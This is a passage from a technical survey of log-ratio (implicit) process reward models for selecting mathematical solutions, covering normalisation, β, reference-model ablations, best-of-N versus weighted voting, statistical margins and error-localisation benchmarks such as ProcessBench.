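Another option is to use the mean log-ratio per token during training. *Limite 1B* (2026) does this for DPO to keep length differences from affecting the gap between two responses. It sets β to 5, which for a 100-token response is equivalent to β = 0.05 on the summed log-ratio. Reusing an ordinary β with the mean would greatly weaken the link to the reference model. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) attributes this effect to length normalisation, which significantly lowered its results on two chat benchmarks. *SimPO* (2024) found that normalisation clearly helped DPO in only one setting, where the training data had a strong length bias. These experiments evaluated the tuned models' own answers, so they don't show which rule selects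 best.

### Comparisons on log-ratio scores

The most direct comparison comes from *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which used log-ratio scores to discard weak partial responses during a tree search. A separate reward model chose among the finished responses. GPT-4 compared the results with ordinary best-of-128 selection by the same reward model, on 100 chat prompts with three random seeds.

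| Score for partial responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Total log-ratio | 61.5% |
| Each token weighted by 1/position | 62.1% |
| Exponentially shrinking weights | 57.0% |
| Mean log-ratio per token | 59.1% |
| Tuned model's log-probability, total | 21.7% |
| Tuned model's log-probability, mean | 22.0% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of 2.4 to 2.9 points, so the first four rows can't be reliably ranked. The comparison of total and mean is especially weak because the search cuts all partial responses in a round at the same length, so dividing by length changes the ranking only when some responses have already ended.

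Qiu and colleagues also ranked finished responses by log-ratio. With a limit of 192 tokens, the total log-ratio did better than the separate reward model, but with 384 tokens it did much worse. Weighting by position gave similar results. Length drift might explain the drop, but they did not test this. PRIME-RL uses the lowest step score for its first released pair and the total for its second, but the two pairs were also trained differently.

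None of this shows which rule is best for mathematics. Once the token log-ratios are saved, testing every rule on a few hundred labelled problems takes almost no computing time. The rules for search and for error detection need separate tests. For instance, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that dividing a step's score by its token count did not work well for judging individual steps.

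### What β changes

After training, β does not affect best-of-N selection by total, mean, minimum or any fixed weighted sum, because it only rescales these scores.

This changes when the scores pass through a sigmoid (logistic) function before averaging. A sigmoid preserves the order of single scores but can change the order of their averages. For X, Y and Z, the average sigmoid values are 0.59, 0.55 and 0.52, so X wins. With β ten times larger, they are 0.67, 0.88 and 0.73, and Y wins. A small β keeps the scores in the nearly straight middle of the curve, where the average behaves like a mean of the raw scores. A large β pushes each step's value towards 0 or 1, so the average is close to the share of steps with positive scores.

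Multiplying sigmoid values also penalises longer solutions. A log-ratio score near zero has a sigmoid value near 0.5, so each additional step with such a score roughly halves the product. The product is 0.30 for Y, which has two steps, 0.17 for X, and 0.0004 for Z, which has twelve. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies step scores for models that output probabilities of correctness, but uses the lowest step score for log-ratio scores. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) notes that earlier work on sequence scoring had already established the length bias of unnormalised products.

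Cutoffs also depend on β. One can judge whether a step is correct by applying a sigmoid to either the prefix score or the step score, as Gao and colleagues do, and comparing the result with a threshold. PRIME-RL's best thresholds for its two pairs were 0.5015 and 0.5005, which correspond to scores of 0.006 and 0.002. If β is 0.001, a score of 0.002 means a log-ratio of 2. If β is 0.05, the same log-ratio gives a sigmoid value of 0.525, so the 0.5005 threshold would accept many steps that it rejected when β was 0.001.

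### Removing the reference model

The reference model adds a second pass over every candidate, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether scoring needs it. They trained one model with the usual DPO loss and another with a loss that omits the reference model, then used each to score solutions with and without the reference. They also ranked solutions using only the log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before this training. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH-500 at N = 16 and N = 64 for three generators.

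| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24.4 / 28.8 | 55.4 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 72.2 | 51.5 |
| Yes | No | 23.4 / 27.8 | 56.6 / 57.6 | 73.6 / 73.2 | 52.0 |
| No | Yes | 23.4 / 28.4 | 55.2 / 57.6 | 72.0 / 73.2 | 51.6 |
| No | No | 22.6 / 25.6 | 56.4 / 58.2 | 73.2 / 74.0 | 51.7 |
| Untrained model | No | 16.2 / 18.4 | 50.4 / 52.2 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 46.5 |

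With N = 4 included, the average is 50.4 for the pair that uses the reference in both training and scoring, and 45.8 for the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues report 50.2 for the variant trained without the reference, which matches its results when scoring still includes the reference. Without the reference in scoring either, the average is 50.3. Removing the reference model therefore changed the average by at most 0.2 points.

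Their explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already assigns high probabilities to good steps because of its earlier preference training. A good step can therefore receive a small ratio because it is probable under both models, and a bad step can receive too large a ratio because it is improbable under both. Dividing by the reference model's probability thus removes useful information about step quality.

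They also argue that omitting the reference is equivalent to using a uniform one, because its constant log-probability cancels. This is true only when the texts being compared have equal length. A uniform model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens assigns each token a log-probability of −11.8, so dividing by it would add 11.8 to the score for every extra token. The experimental result doesn't depend on this argument, but the experiment used the lowest-step rule, so the result may not carry over to totals.

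The untrained model accounts for much of the improvement. On average across the three generators, a single sample is correct 39.1% of the time. Selecting with the untrained model raises accuracy by 6.7 points, and selecting with the full pair raises it by 11.3. For the 70-billion-parameter generator at N = 64, the untrained model provides 7.8 points of the pair's 9.0-point gain. For Mistral, it provides 8.8 of 19.2, so tuning adds far more for that generator.

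The tuned model's log-probability is the reference model's log-probability plus the log-ratio, so scoring with the tuned model alone combines the reference model's signal with what tuning added. The log-ratio by itself does as well as this combination on average, which suggests that the two signals overlap or that the bias of plain log-probabilities cancels the benefit of the extra information. The effect differed between generators. At N = 64, leaving out the reference in both training and scoring lowered accuracy by 3.2 points (16 problems) for Mistral and raised it by 1.8 points for the largest Llama.

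In other tests, removing the reference model made results much worse. In *RM-Bench* (2024), which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses, the accuracy of four DPO models fell by 6 to 14 points, in one case from 62.1% to 54.4%. *RewardBench* (2024) found clear drops for ten DPO models. In Qiu and colleagues' search, the win rate fell from 61.5% to 21.7%, and length can explain little of this because the partial responses were equally long. These tests mostly concern chat answers, which can easily have ordinary wording without good content, or the reverse. Yuan and colleagues compared solutions to the same maths problem from one generator at a time, which leaves less variation in style for the reference model to remove.

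## Reranking samples, alone and combined with voting

Once every candidate has a single score, a program can return the highest-scoring candidate or use the scores as weights in a vote. The two rules often give different answers from the same samples. Yuan and colleagues ran the main test of log-ratio scores on mathematics and found that the choice of rule also changed which training loss did best.

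### The procedure

Best-of-N needs only the scores. For weighted voting, a program also extracts the final answer from each solution, converts each score to a positive weight and adds up the weights for each answer. The program has to recognise equivalent answers, because treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different would split the votes for one answer. Best-of-N doesn't compare answers, so it also works for proofs. If a user wants a worked solution as well as an answer, the program can return the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

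Suppose six samples give answer A three times with a score of 0.2 each, B twice with 0.7 each, and C once with 0.9. Majority voting returns A, best-of-N returns C, and weighted voting returns B.

### Converting log-ratios to weights

Weighted voting usually uses the verifier's scores directly as weights, as in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). This works if all scores are positive, as they are for an explicit process reward model that outputs probabilities. Log-ratio scores can be negative, and the lowest step score of a long solution usually is. Each additional vote with a negative score lowers its answer's total.

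Subtracting 1 from each of the six scores above shows the problem. The samples keep the same order, but A's samples now score −0.8, B's −0.3 and C's −0.1. The table shows the totals for several ways of turning these scores, s, into weights.

| Weight | A (three samples) | B (two samples) | C (one sample) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, without conversion | −2.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | C |
| Logistic function of s | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.48 | A |
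| $e^{s}$ | 1.35 | 1.48 | 0.90 | B |
| $e^{s/0.1}$ | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 | C |
| $e^{s/10}$ | 2.77 | 1.94 | 0.99 | A |

If the scores are summed without conversion, C wins mainly because it has only one negative number to add. The logistic function makes every weight positive, but it also makes the weights almost equal when the scores are small. With β = 0.05, log-ratios between −2 and 2 give scores between −0.1 and 0.1 and weights between 0.475 and 0.525. Ten votes at the bottom of that range beat nine votes at the top, so the scores do little more than break ties.

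With exponential weights, $e^{s/\tau}$ for a positive constant τ, adding the same number to all scores for a problem multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the winner doesn't change. The unknown constant β log Z, which differs between problems, therefore has no effect on the vote. A very small τ gives best-of-N and a very large one gives majority voting. The best value in between depends on the generator and the scorer, so choosing it requires some labelled validation problems.

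Setting τ = β might seem the natural choice, because for total log-ratio scores the weight is then the plain ratio of the two models' probabilities. If the reference model is also the generator, the average weight given to an answer has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer}(y)=a\}\right]=\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a)$$

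which is the tuned model's own probability of giving that answer. The vote would then estimate the answer that the tuned model gives most often. This is a bad target if tuning has damaged the model as a solver, as it did for the DPO pair of Yuan and colleagues. The estimate is also unstable, since log-ratios can differ by tens between solutions and a single sample can then outweigh all the others. A larger τ reduces both problems.

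Yuan and colleagues write that they aggregate the scores of responses with the same answer, but they do not specify a mapping to positive weights. They score each solution by its lowest step score, so anyone repeating their voting experiment has to choose a mapping, and the choice could change the result.

### Best-of-N results on MATH-500

The main experiment compares implicit process reward models with explicit ones on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Yuan and colleagues sampled up to 64 solutions per problem from each of three generators at temperature 0.5, which makes samples less varied than the model's unmodified probabilities would. They gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step and kept the solution with the highest score.

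Two of the explicit baselines, AutoPSV and a reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, use the same problems and solutions as the log-ratio pairs. AutoPSV trains a verifier on whole-solution labels, uses its predictions to label the steps, and then trains it further on those step labels. Two more explicit models, from the open-source project RLHFlow, were trained on different data. The table gives accuracy in percent for N = 4, 16 and 64.

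| Scorer | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 63.2 | 44.6 | 9.6 | 39.1 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 71.8 / 71.2 / 72.2 | 54.0 / 55.4 / 57.0 | 18.6 / 24.4 / 28.8 | 50.4 |
| Log-ratio, NCA | 69.0 / 73.0 / 71.6 | 52.4 / 53.4 / 55.2 | 18.6 / 23.8 / 28.0 | 49.4 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 70.6 / 67.0 / 67.2 | 52.6 / 54.4 / 53.0 | 18.8 / 24.0 / 28.0 | 48.4 |
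| Log-ratio, KTO | 72.6 / 67.0 / 67.2 | 49.6 / 51.8 / 50.8 | 15.6 / 18.4 / 18.6 | 45.7 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, reimplemented | 68.6 / 69.4 / 68.8 | 50.0 / 51.4 / 52.8 | 17.6 / 24.4 / 26.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, reimplemented | – / 65.4 / 62.4 | 52.2 / 51.4 / 52.2 | 16.6 / 20.6 / 22.2 | 45.7 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 70.8 / 71.0 / 71.2 | 51.8 / 52.0 / 50.6 | 19.4 / 25.2 / 30.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 68.6 / 70.4 / 73.0 | 54.4 / 54.2 / 55.8 | 17.2 / 23.0 / 25.2 | 49.1 |

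Four other released reward models, three of them outcome reward models, averaged between 45.6% and 46.9%.

The comparison with *Math-Shepherd* is the fairest because both methods use the same training solutions. Without any step labels, the DPO pair did better than Math-Shepherd in eight of nine settings and tied in the other, with an average lead of 2.6 points. This supports the main claim of Yuan and colleagues.

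Their broader claim that all four losses outperform the baselines is too strong. KTO averaged 45.7%, the same as AutoPSV and two points below *Math-Shepherd*. It also fell just short of the untuned reference model, which averaged 45.8% when it ranked solutions by its own log-probabilities. Cross-entropy beat both reimplementations but not the two RLHFlow models.

DPO has the highest average accuracy, but it ranked first in only two of the nine settings, while the RLHFlow models ranked first in five. The training data may explain part of this pattern. The model trained on Mistral data ranked first in all three Mistral settings, and the DPO pair, trained on samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranked first with that generator at N = 16 and 64. Comparing the two methods themselves would require training both on the same solutions.

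The benefit of a larger N depends on the generator. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the DPO pair gained 8.6 points over a single sample at N = 4 and only 0.4 more by N = 64. For Mistral, it gained 9.0 points at N = 4 and another 10.2 by N = 64. Mistral rarely solves these problems, so four samples often contain no correct solution to select.

### Comparison with majority voting

Majority voting needs neither of the two models, so it is a strong baseline for the compute it uses. Yuan and colleagues averaged accuracy over the generators and values of N and found that weighted voting, which combines the model pair's scores with voting, was better than either alone. KTO and cross-entropy did not surpass majority voting on their own, but both did in weighted voting, where cross-entropy became the best of the four losses.

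If that average covers the same nine settings as the table, majority voting must have reached at least 48.4%, the average for cross-entropy. It would then have beaten both reimplemented explicit models and four of the six released reward models. Most of the scorers in this experiment were therefore probably worse than majority voting, which needs no training.

Averaging over N probably also helps the scorers in this comparison. For rewards learned from demonstrations, Fanconi and colleagues found that the advantage of scores over voting shrank as the number of samples grew, so comparing the two separately at each N would be more useful than averaging.

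Weighted voting can beat either reranking or voting alone because the votes and the scores tend to fail on different samples. A flawed solution that scores highly often has an answer that few other samples share, so a more popular answer can have a greater total weight. A popular wrong answer can lose if its solutions all score poorly.

Cross-entropy and KTO gained the most from voting, possibly because they train on single solutions. This pushes the scores of right and wrong solutions to opposite sides of a threshold, which may make the scores more suitable as weights, whereas DPO trains only the gap between two scores. A simpler possibility is that cross-entropy and KTO had more room to improve because they started below majority voting. The best loss for best-of-N may not be the best for weighted voting, so a team should compare losses under the selection rule it plans to use.

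### Why accuracy can fall as N grows

With the 70-billion-parameter generator, the cross-entropy pair fell from 70.6% at N = 4 to 67.2% at N = 64, and KTO fell from 72.6% to 67.2%. AutoPSV reached only 62.4% at N = 64, below the 63.2% for a single sample. Additional samples can only increase the chance that a correct solution is available, so the selection must have become worse.

A larger pool gives a scorer more chances to make a serious mistake. Suppose that for one problem a share p of the generator's samples is right, a share q is wrong but scores higher than any right solution, and the remaining samples are wrong and score lower. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains at least one right solution and no high-scoring wrong one, which has probability

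$$(1-q)^N-(1-p-q)^N$$

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.01, the chance of selecting a right solution is 60% for one sample, 94% for four, 85% for 16 and 53% for 64. The scorer's accuracy on each individual sample stays the same, but at N = 64 there is a 47% chance that the pool contains a wrong solution that scores higher than every right one. Cobbe and colleagues explained their verifier's decline beyond about 400 candidates in the same way.

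Voting protects against this kind of error. In the example, 64 samples contain on average about 38 right solutions and fewer than one of the high-scoring wrong ones. In a weighted vote, one such wrong solution would need roughly 38 times the weight of a right one to win, which very steep exponential weights could give it.

The decline also follows a pattern in the training data. In the paired data used for DPO and NCA, each problem contributes equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The same is true for the cross-entropy pair that Yuan and colleagues trained on data balanced by problem. The table shows the log-ratio pairs' results with the largest generator.

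| Training loss | Equal numbers for each problem | N = 4 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| NCA | Yes | 69.0 | 71.6 |
| Cross-entropy, balanced by problem | Yes | 69.4 | 72.0 |
| Cross-entropy | No | 70.6 | 67.2 |
| Cross-entropy, balanced over the whole dataset | No | 68.6 | 67.0 |
| KTO | No | 72.6 | 67.2 |

All three pairs trained with this balance improved from N = 4 to N = 64, and all three trained without it got worse. This is probably because, without the balance, most right solutions belong to easy problems. The pair can then reduce its loss by learning features of easy problems, such as short solutions, which do not help it choose among solutions to one problem. If each problem has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, features of the problem alone cannot predict the label. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and balancing by problem lowered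 Mistral's accuracy at N = 64 from 28.0% to 26.2%.

For a strong generator, the pattern is a reason to balance the training data by problem, if enough labelled solutions are available, and to choose N by experiment. One can save 64 scored samples for each validation problem, draw many random subsets of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and average the accuracy for each size. This needs no new samples and gives a less noisy curve than a single draw at each N.

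### Statistical margins

Many of the differences in these tables are small for a test with 500 problems. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy near 50% on 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points on either side. Averaging over the nine settings reduces this error less than it would if the settings were independent, because all nine use the same problems and trained scorers.

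Comparing two scorers on the same problems is more precise, since only the problems that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If the first scorer alone is right on b problems and the second alone on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. For Llama-3.1-8B at N = 64, the DPO pair was right on 21 more problems than *Math-Shepherd*, a lead of 4.2 points. That lead would be 2.4 standard errors if b + c were 75, which is unlikely to be chance, but only 1.6 if b + c were 175. Papers should publish results for each problem, or at least b and c.

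The gains over a single sample are far too large to be due to chance. The DPO pair's lead over *Math-Shepherd* is probably real too, because it is large and consistent, although each method had only one training run. The DPO pair's lead over the RLHFlow models (1.3 points, or six to seven problems) and cross-entropy's lead over *Math-Shepherd* (three problems) are too small to rank the methods. If two scorers differ on 15% of problems, about 3,550 problems are needed for a 1.3-point lead to equal two standard errors.

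The fall from 70.6% to 67.2% for cross-entropy is a difference of 17 problems and could be partly chance. The similar decline for KTO is only weak evidence that the fall is real, because both pairs chose from the same samples.

### Baselines

Showing that log-ratio scores select well requires several comparisons on the same pool of candidates. The last column shows the available figures from Yuan and colleagues, averaged over N = 4, 16 and 64.

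| Baseline | What a comparison with it measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Whether the scores contain any useful information | 39.1% |
| Majority voting | Whether scoring is worth the cost compared with counting answers | Probably at least 48.4% |
| Generator's log-probability | Whether a second model and extra training were necessary | 50.5% (Llama-3.1-8B only) |
| Reference model alone | What tuning added | 45.8% |
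| Current explicit process reward model | Whether the method is competitive | 49.1% |
| Best possible choice | How much accuracy the selector still loses | Not reported |

The figure for the generator's log-probability covers only one generator because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both a generator and the reference model. The DPO pair averaged 55.5% on the same samples, a gain of five points. Coverage is the accuracy of the best possible choice. Without it, we can't tell whether a selector that stops improving has reached the highest accuracy its candidates allow.

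A weak scorer can look good if it isn't compared with majority voting. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tests an explicit model that selects among eight solutions to logic problems, and also reports results for majority voting and the best possible choice. With a Llama generator, the stated averages are 59.1% for the model and 57.4% for majority voting. But the seven accuracies listed for majority voting average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead. The model did better than voting on three datasets and worse on four.

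Using published samples makes results easier to compare. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* takes the Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B candidates for its best-of-N tests from Yuan and colleagues. It adds 64 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampled at temperature 0.7 with at most 1,024 tokens each.

### Scoring cost

Yuan and colleagues measured GPU time for the whole of best-of-N and set the time for sampling the solutions to 100.

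| Generator | Sampling only | With one scoring model | With a log-ratio pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 200.9 | 301.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 171.1 | 241.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 111.1 | 122.2 |

These totals are consistent with each other, since two models add almost exactly twice as much time as one. But the preprint separately lists the single scoring model's time as 33.5, 29.4 and 9.1, when it should be 100.9, 71.1 and 11.1 according to the totals. The listed numbers equal these expected times as percentages of the totals for the log-ratio pair, so they probably ended up in the wrong row. Anyone citing them should check the version that Yuan and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025.

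A stricter comparison with majority voting would give both methods the same amount of time. Going by the timings, sampling 64 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and scoring them with a pair takes as long as sampling about 155 solutions and counting their answers. The equivalent number is about 193 for Mistral and 78 for the largest Llama. Scoring may still be the better use of the time, since majority voting gains little from more samples once the most common answer is clear, but a comparison at equal N does not establish this.

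Faster software could reduce the time scoring takes. Yuan and colleagues sampled with vLLM, a program built for fast text generation, but scored with a general-purpose library. Scoring needs one pass per solution instead of one per token, so it should take much less time than sampling with a model of the same size. A program can also skip scoring when all the candidates for a problem have the same final answer, because no selection rule could then change the result. This may apply to a large share of the problems on an easy benchmark.

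### Newer explicit models

In 2026 Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, introduced an explicit process reward model that learns from both step labels and whole-solution labels. Reasoning state propagation (RSP) estimates the probability that a solution contains no unresolved error. At each step the model outputs a break probability b, the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability r, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability g that the reasoning is valid then follows from its previous value:

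$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\,r_t,\qquad g_0=1$$

In one example, a solution rationalises the denominator of 7/√75. After three steps, g is 0.987. The fourth step cancels a common factor of 7 that does not exist. The model gives this step a break probability b of 0.600 and a repair probability r of 0.358, so g falls to 0.399. The fifth step correctly simplifies √75, with b = 0.018 and r = 0.682, and g rises to 0.802. The final value of g is the score for best-of-N. A label for the whole solution trains this final value directly and, through the formula, the break and repair probabilities of earlier steps.

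Gan and colleagues tested RSP on MATH-500 with six generators. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. It also gives separate results for one of the generators, a Qwen3 model that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and writes long reasoning before it answers.

| Scorer | Training labels | Six generators | DeepSeek-R1 distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | – | 64.4 | 51.6 |
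| Standard explicit model | Steps | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| Outcome-supervised value model (OVM) | Whole solutions | 73.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Steps, from a much larger dataset | 74.1 | 61.0 |
| RSP | Both | 74.4 | 63.3 |

The experiment includes neither majority voting nor a log-ratio pair, whether the original kind or the later variant that Gao and colleagues train on every prefix. It therefore cannot show whether RSP selects better than either method. The top three scorers are within half a point of one another, too close to rank on 500 problems. Averaging over N would also hide any decline in large pools.

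The results are still relevant to the log-ratio method because they show whether step labels help in choosing among finished solutions. Without step labels, RSP averaged 74.2%, only 0.2 points less than with them. OVM also uses only whole-solution labels, which it assigns to every step as the training target. Step labels therefore seem to add little in best-of-N, as Yuan and colleagues also found. But OVM is a single explicit model, so it avoids step labels without needing a reference model. A new test of a log-ratio pair should include OVM, trained on the same labels, as a baseline.

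The DeepSeek-R1 results are only limited evidence about long reasoning. The model's single-sample accuracy was 51.6%, far below the 77.4% of the smaller Qwen3-4B in the same experiment, possibly because a length limit cut off many of its solutions before they reached an answer. If so, a scorer could improve accuracy a lot just by avoiding unfinished solutions. The standard explicit model did worse than random choice on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which shows that a scorer that helps with most generators can still harm the results of another.

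Neither this experiment nor the one by Yuan and colleagues tests log-ratio scores on long reasoning or on harder problems such as those of AIME, a competition for school students. Yuan and colleagues used generators released in 2023 and 2024 that write fairly short solutions. Reasoning thousands of tokens long could worsen the length biases of both the total and the lowest-step rule. Reasoning models also make voting a stronger competitor. When Park and colleagues measured voting on AIME, it came within about eight points of the best possible choice.

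### Log-ratio scores outside mathematics

*DPRM* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a log-ratio pair with explicit reward models on questions that require combining several facts. The questions come from two datasets, WebQSP and CWQ, and their answers are in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The scorers selected among eight candidates. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the generated output contained a correct answer.

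| Scorer | Type | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B alone) | – | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Skywork | Outcome reward model | 73.3 | 57.6 |
| ArmoRM | Outcome reward model | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Explicit process reward model | 73.2 | 55.4 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Explicit process reward model | 68.2 | 57.2 |
| DPO pair of Yuan and colleagues | Log-ratio | 72.7 | 56.5 |
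| Pair trained on graph paths | Log-ratio | 73.5 | 63.4 |

The DPO pair led in mathematics but ranked third among the five existing scorers on both of these datasets. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that process reward models have less of an advantage here because the questions need only a few reasoning steps.

Their own pair did better, especially on CWQ, where it led the best existing scorer by 5.9 points. They trained it with DPO on paths through the knowledge graph that connect the entity in a question to its answer, matching each correct path with a wrong version made by changing an entity, changing a relation or breaking the chain between two facts. Making these examples requires no sampled solutions and no grading. The result suggests that training on deliberately corrupted demonstrations can produce a useful log-ratio scorer, at least when errors take a few predictable forms.

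The complete DPRM system uses this pair to choose facts and a second pair to choose reasoning steps. It reached 87.2% on WebQSP and 73.0% on CWQ. Much of this performance may come from retrieving facts from the graph, since existing retrieval methods without a reward model reached up to 86.6% and 62.6%. The comparison also includes neither a random choice among the eight candidates nor a majority vote. The large gains over Llama-3.1-8B alone therefore do not show how much the scores contributed.

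## Testing whether step scores locate errors

A pair of models can choose well among finished solutions even if its step scores are wrong. Training adjusts only the total log-ratio score of each solution, and many sets of step scores add up to the same total. Testing whether low step scores fall on mistakes requires solutions in which people have marked the errors.

### One total, many divisions

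Suppose a shop reduces a $40 shirt by 25% and then adds 10% tax, so the right price is $33. The table shows a wrong solution and two ways a tuned model could divide a total score of −1.0 among the solution's steps.

| Step | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| The discount is 25% of 40, which is 10. | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The reduced price is 40 − 10 = 20. | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| The tax is 10% of 20, which is 2. | −0.1 | 0.1 |
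| The shirt costs 20 + 2 = 22 dollars. | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Total | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The score drops at the mistake in Division A and at the answer in Division B. Both divisions have a cross-entropy loss of 0.31 and the same DPO loss against any given correct solution, so neither loss favors Division A. Their total scores are also the same, so best-of-N selection by total score doesn't distinguish them. Selecting by lowest step score hardly helps, since a correct solution whose lowest step scores −0.3 would rank above both −1.1 and −1.4.

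For an ideally trained pair of models, the identity between prefix scores and final scores determines how the final score is divided among the steps, because it derives each prefix score from the final scores of all possible completions. Real training covers only a few solutions per problem, so the division also depends on how the tuned model generalises to completions that training never included. Gao and colleagues warn that the resulting step scores may reflect formatting or other features that merely accompany success.

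Some released models behave as in Division B. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* examined eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and recorded which step received the lowest score. For both of PRIME-RL's released pairs, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. The same was true of two explicit process reward models. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the final step of a six-step solution would do so 17% of the time. With these models, the lowest-step rule therefore often ranks solutions by the step that states the answer. A low final score is not necessarily misplaced, because many of these solutions contain no error.

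### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions to maths problems. The task is to identify the first wrong step in each solution or report that all steps are correct. Only the first error counts because the steps after it are hard to judge. In the shirt example, a later step correctly calculates 10% of 20 as 2, but 20 is the wrong price.

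The problems come from GSM8K and three datasets of competition problems up to olympiad level.

| Source | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error | Share of right-answer solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% |

Twelve Llama and Qwen models wrote the solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also redrew the step boundaries so that each step was a logical unit. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first error. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The remaining errors are probably easier to identify than those in an unfiltered sample.

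The benchmark's F1 score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of erroneous solutions for which the verdict names the right step, and b the share of error-free solutions that the verdict accepts. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

which is the harmonic mean of the two. With a = 60% and b = 90%, F1 is 72. A scorer that accepts everything has b = 100% but a = 0, so its F1 is zero. Random verdicts get more than zero. For a six-step solution with any error in the third step, flagging each step at random 20% of the time gives a = 13%, b = 26% and an F1 of 17. The overall result is the average F1 over the four sources.

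The last column of the table shows another reason why best-of-N is a poor test of step scores. Best-of-N counts a solution as a success if its answer is right, even if its reasoning contains a mistake. A scorer can therefore lose accuracy by correctly penalising such a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found this kind of reversal among explicit models trained on three kinds of step labels.

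| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The models' best-of-8 results, averaged over seven benchmarks, differ by only one point, so their order may be due to chance. But the models differ greatly in their ability to find errors, and the best-of-8 results don't show this.

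### From a log-ratio to a verdict

A log-ratio pair produces a score for each step, but ProcessBench requires a single verdict for each solution. The usual conversion passes each step's score through the logistic function and compares the result with a threshold. The first step below the threshold is the predicted error, and if there is none, the verdict is that the solution is correct. Applying a threshold of −0.5 to the raw step scores would locate the mistake in Division A but wrongly flag the final step in Division B.

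For models that output scores without a natural cutoff, Zheng and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the GSM8K part, then apply it to the other three parts. Because the threshold is tuned on GSM8K, the result there is slightly optimistic. Even a model pair trained without step labels needs some solutions with marked errors to set this threshold before it can give verdicts.

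One can apply the threshold to prefix scores instead, but then earlier steps affect the result. If the first step in Division A scored 1.2 instead of 0.2, the prefix score after the mistake would be 0.1, and a threshold of −0.5 would miss the error. A run of slightly negative but correct steps could cause a false alarm. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* also considers the difference and ratio between the logistic values of consecutive prefix scores, and chooses the best rule for each model on GSM8K.

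A single threshold also has to work across problems, although their scores are not comparable. Even an ideally trained pair gives a fatal mistake a much lower score on an easy problem than on a hard one, so a threshold chosen on GSM8K may miss errors on harder problems.

### Training on every prefix

Gao and colleagues address the undetermined division by training on the scores of unfinished solutions. Their implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) still consists of a tuned model and a reference model, but its loss uses the average log-ratio per token up to each position t:

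$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

This is the prefix score divided by the number of tokens, which keeps long prefixes from having larger scores merely because of their length. With l = 1 for a solution with a right answer and l = 0 for one with a wrong answer, the loss is

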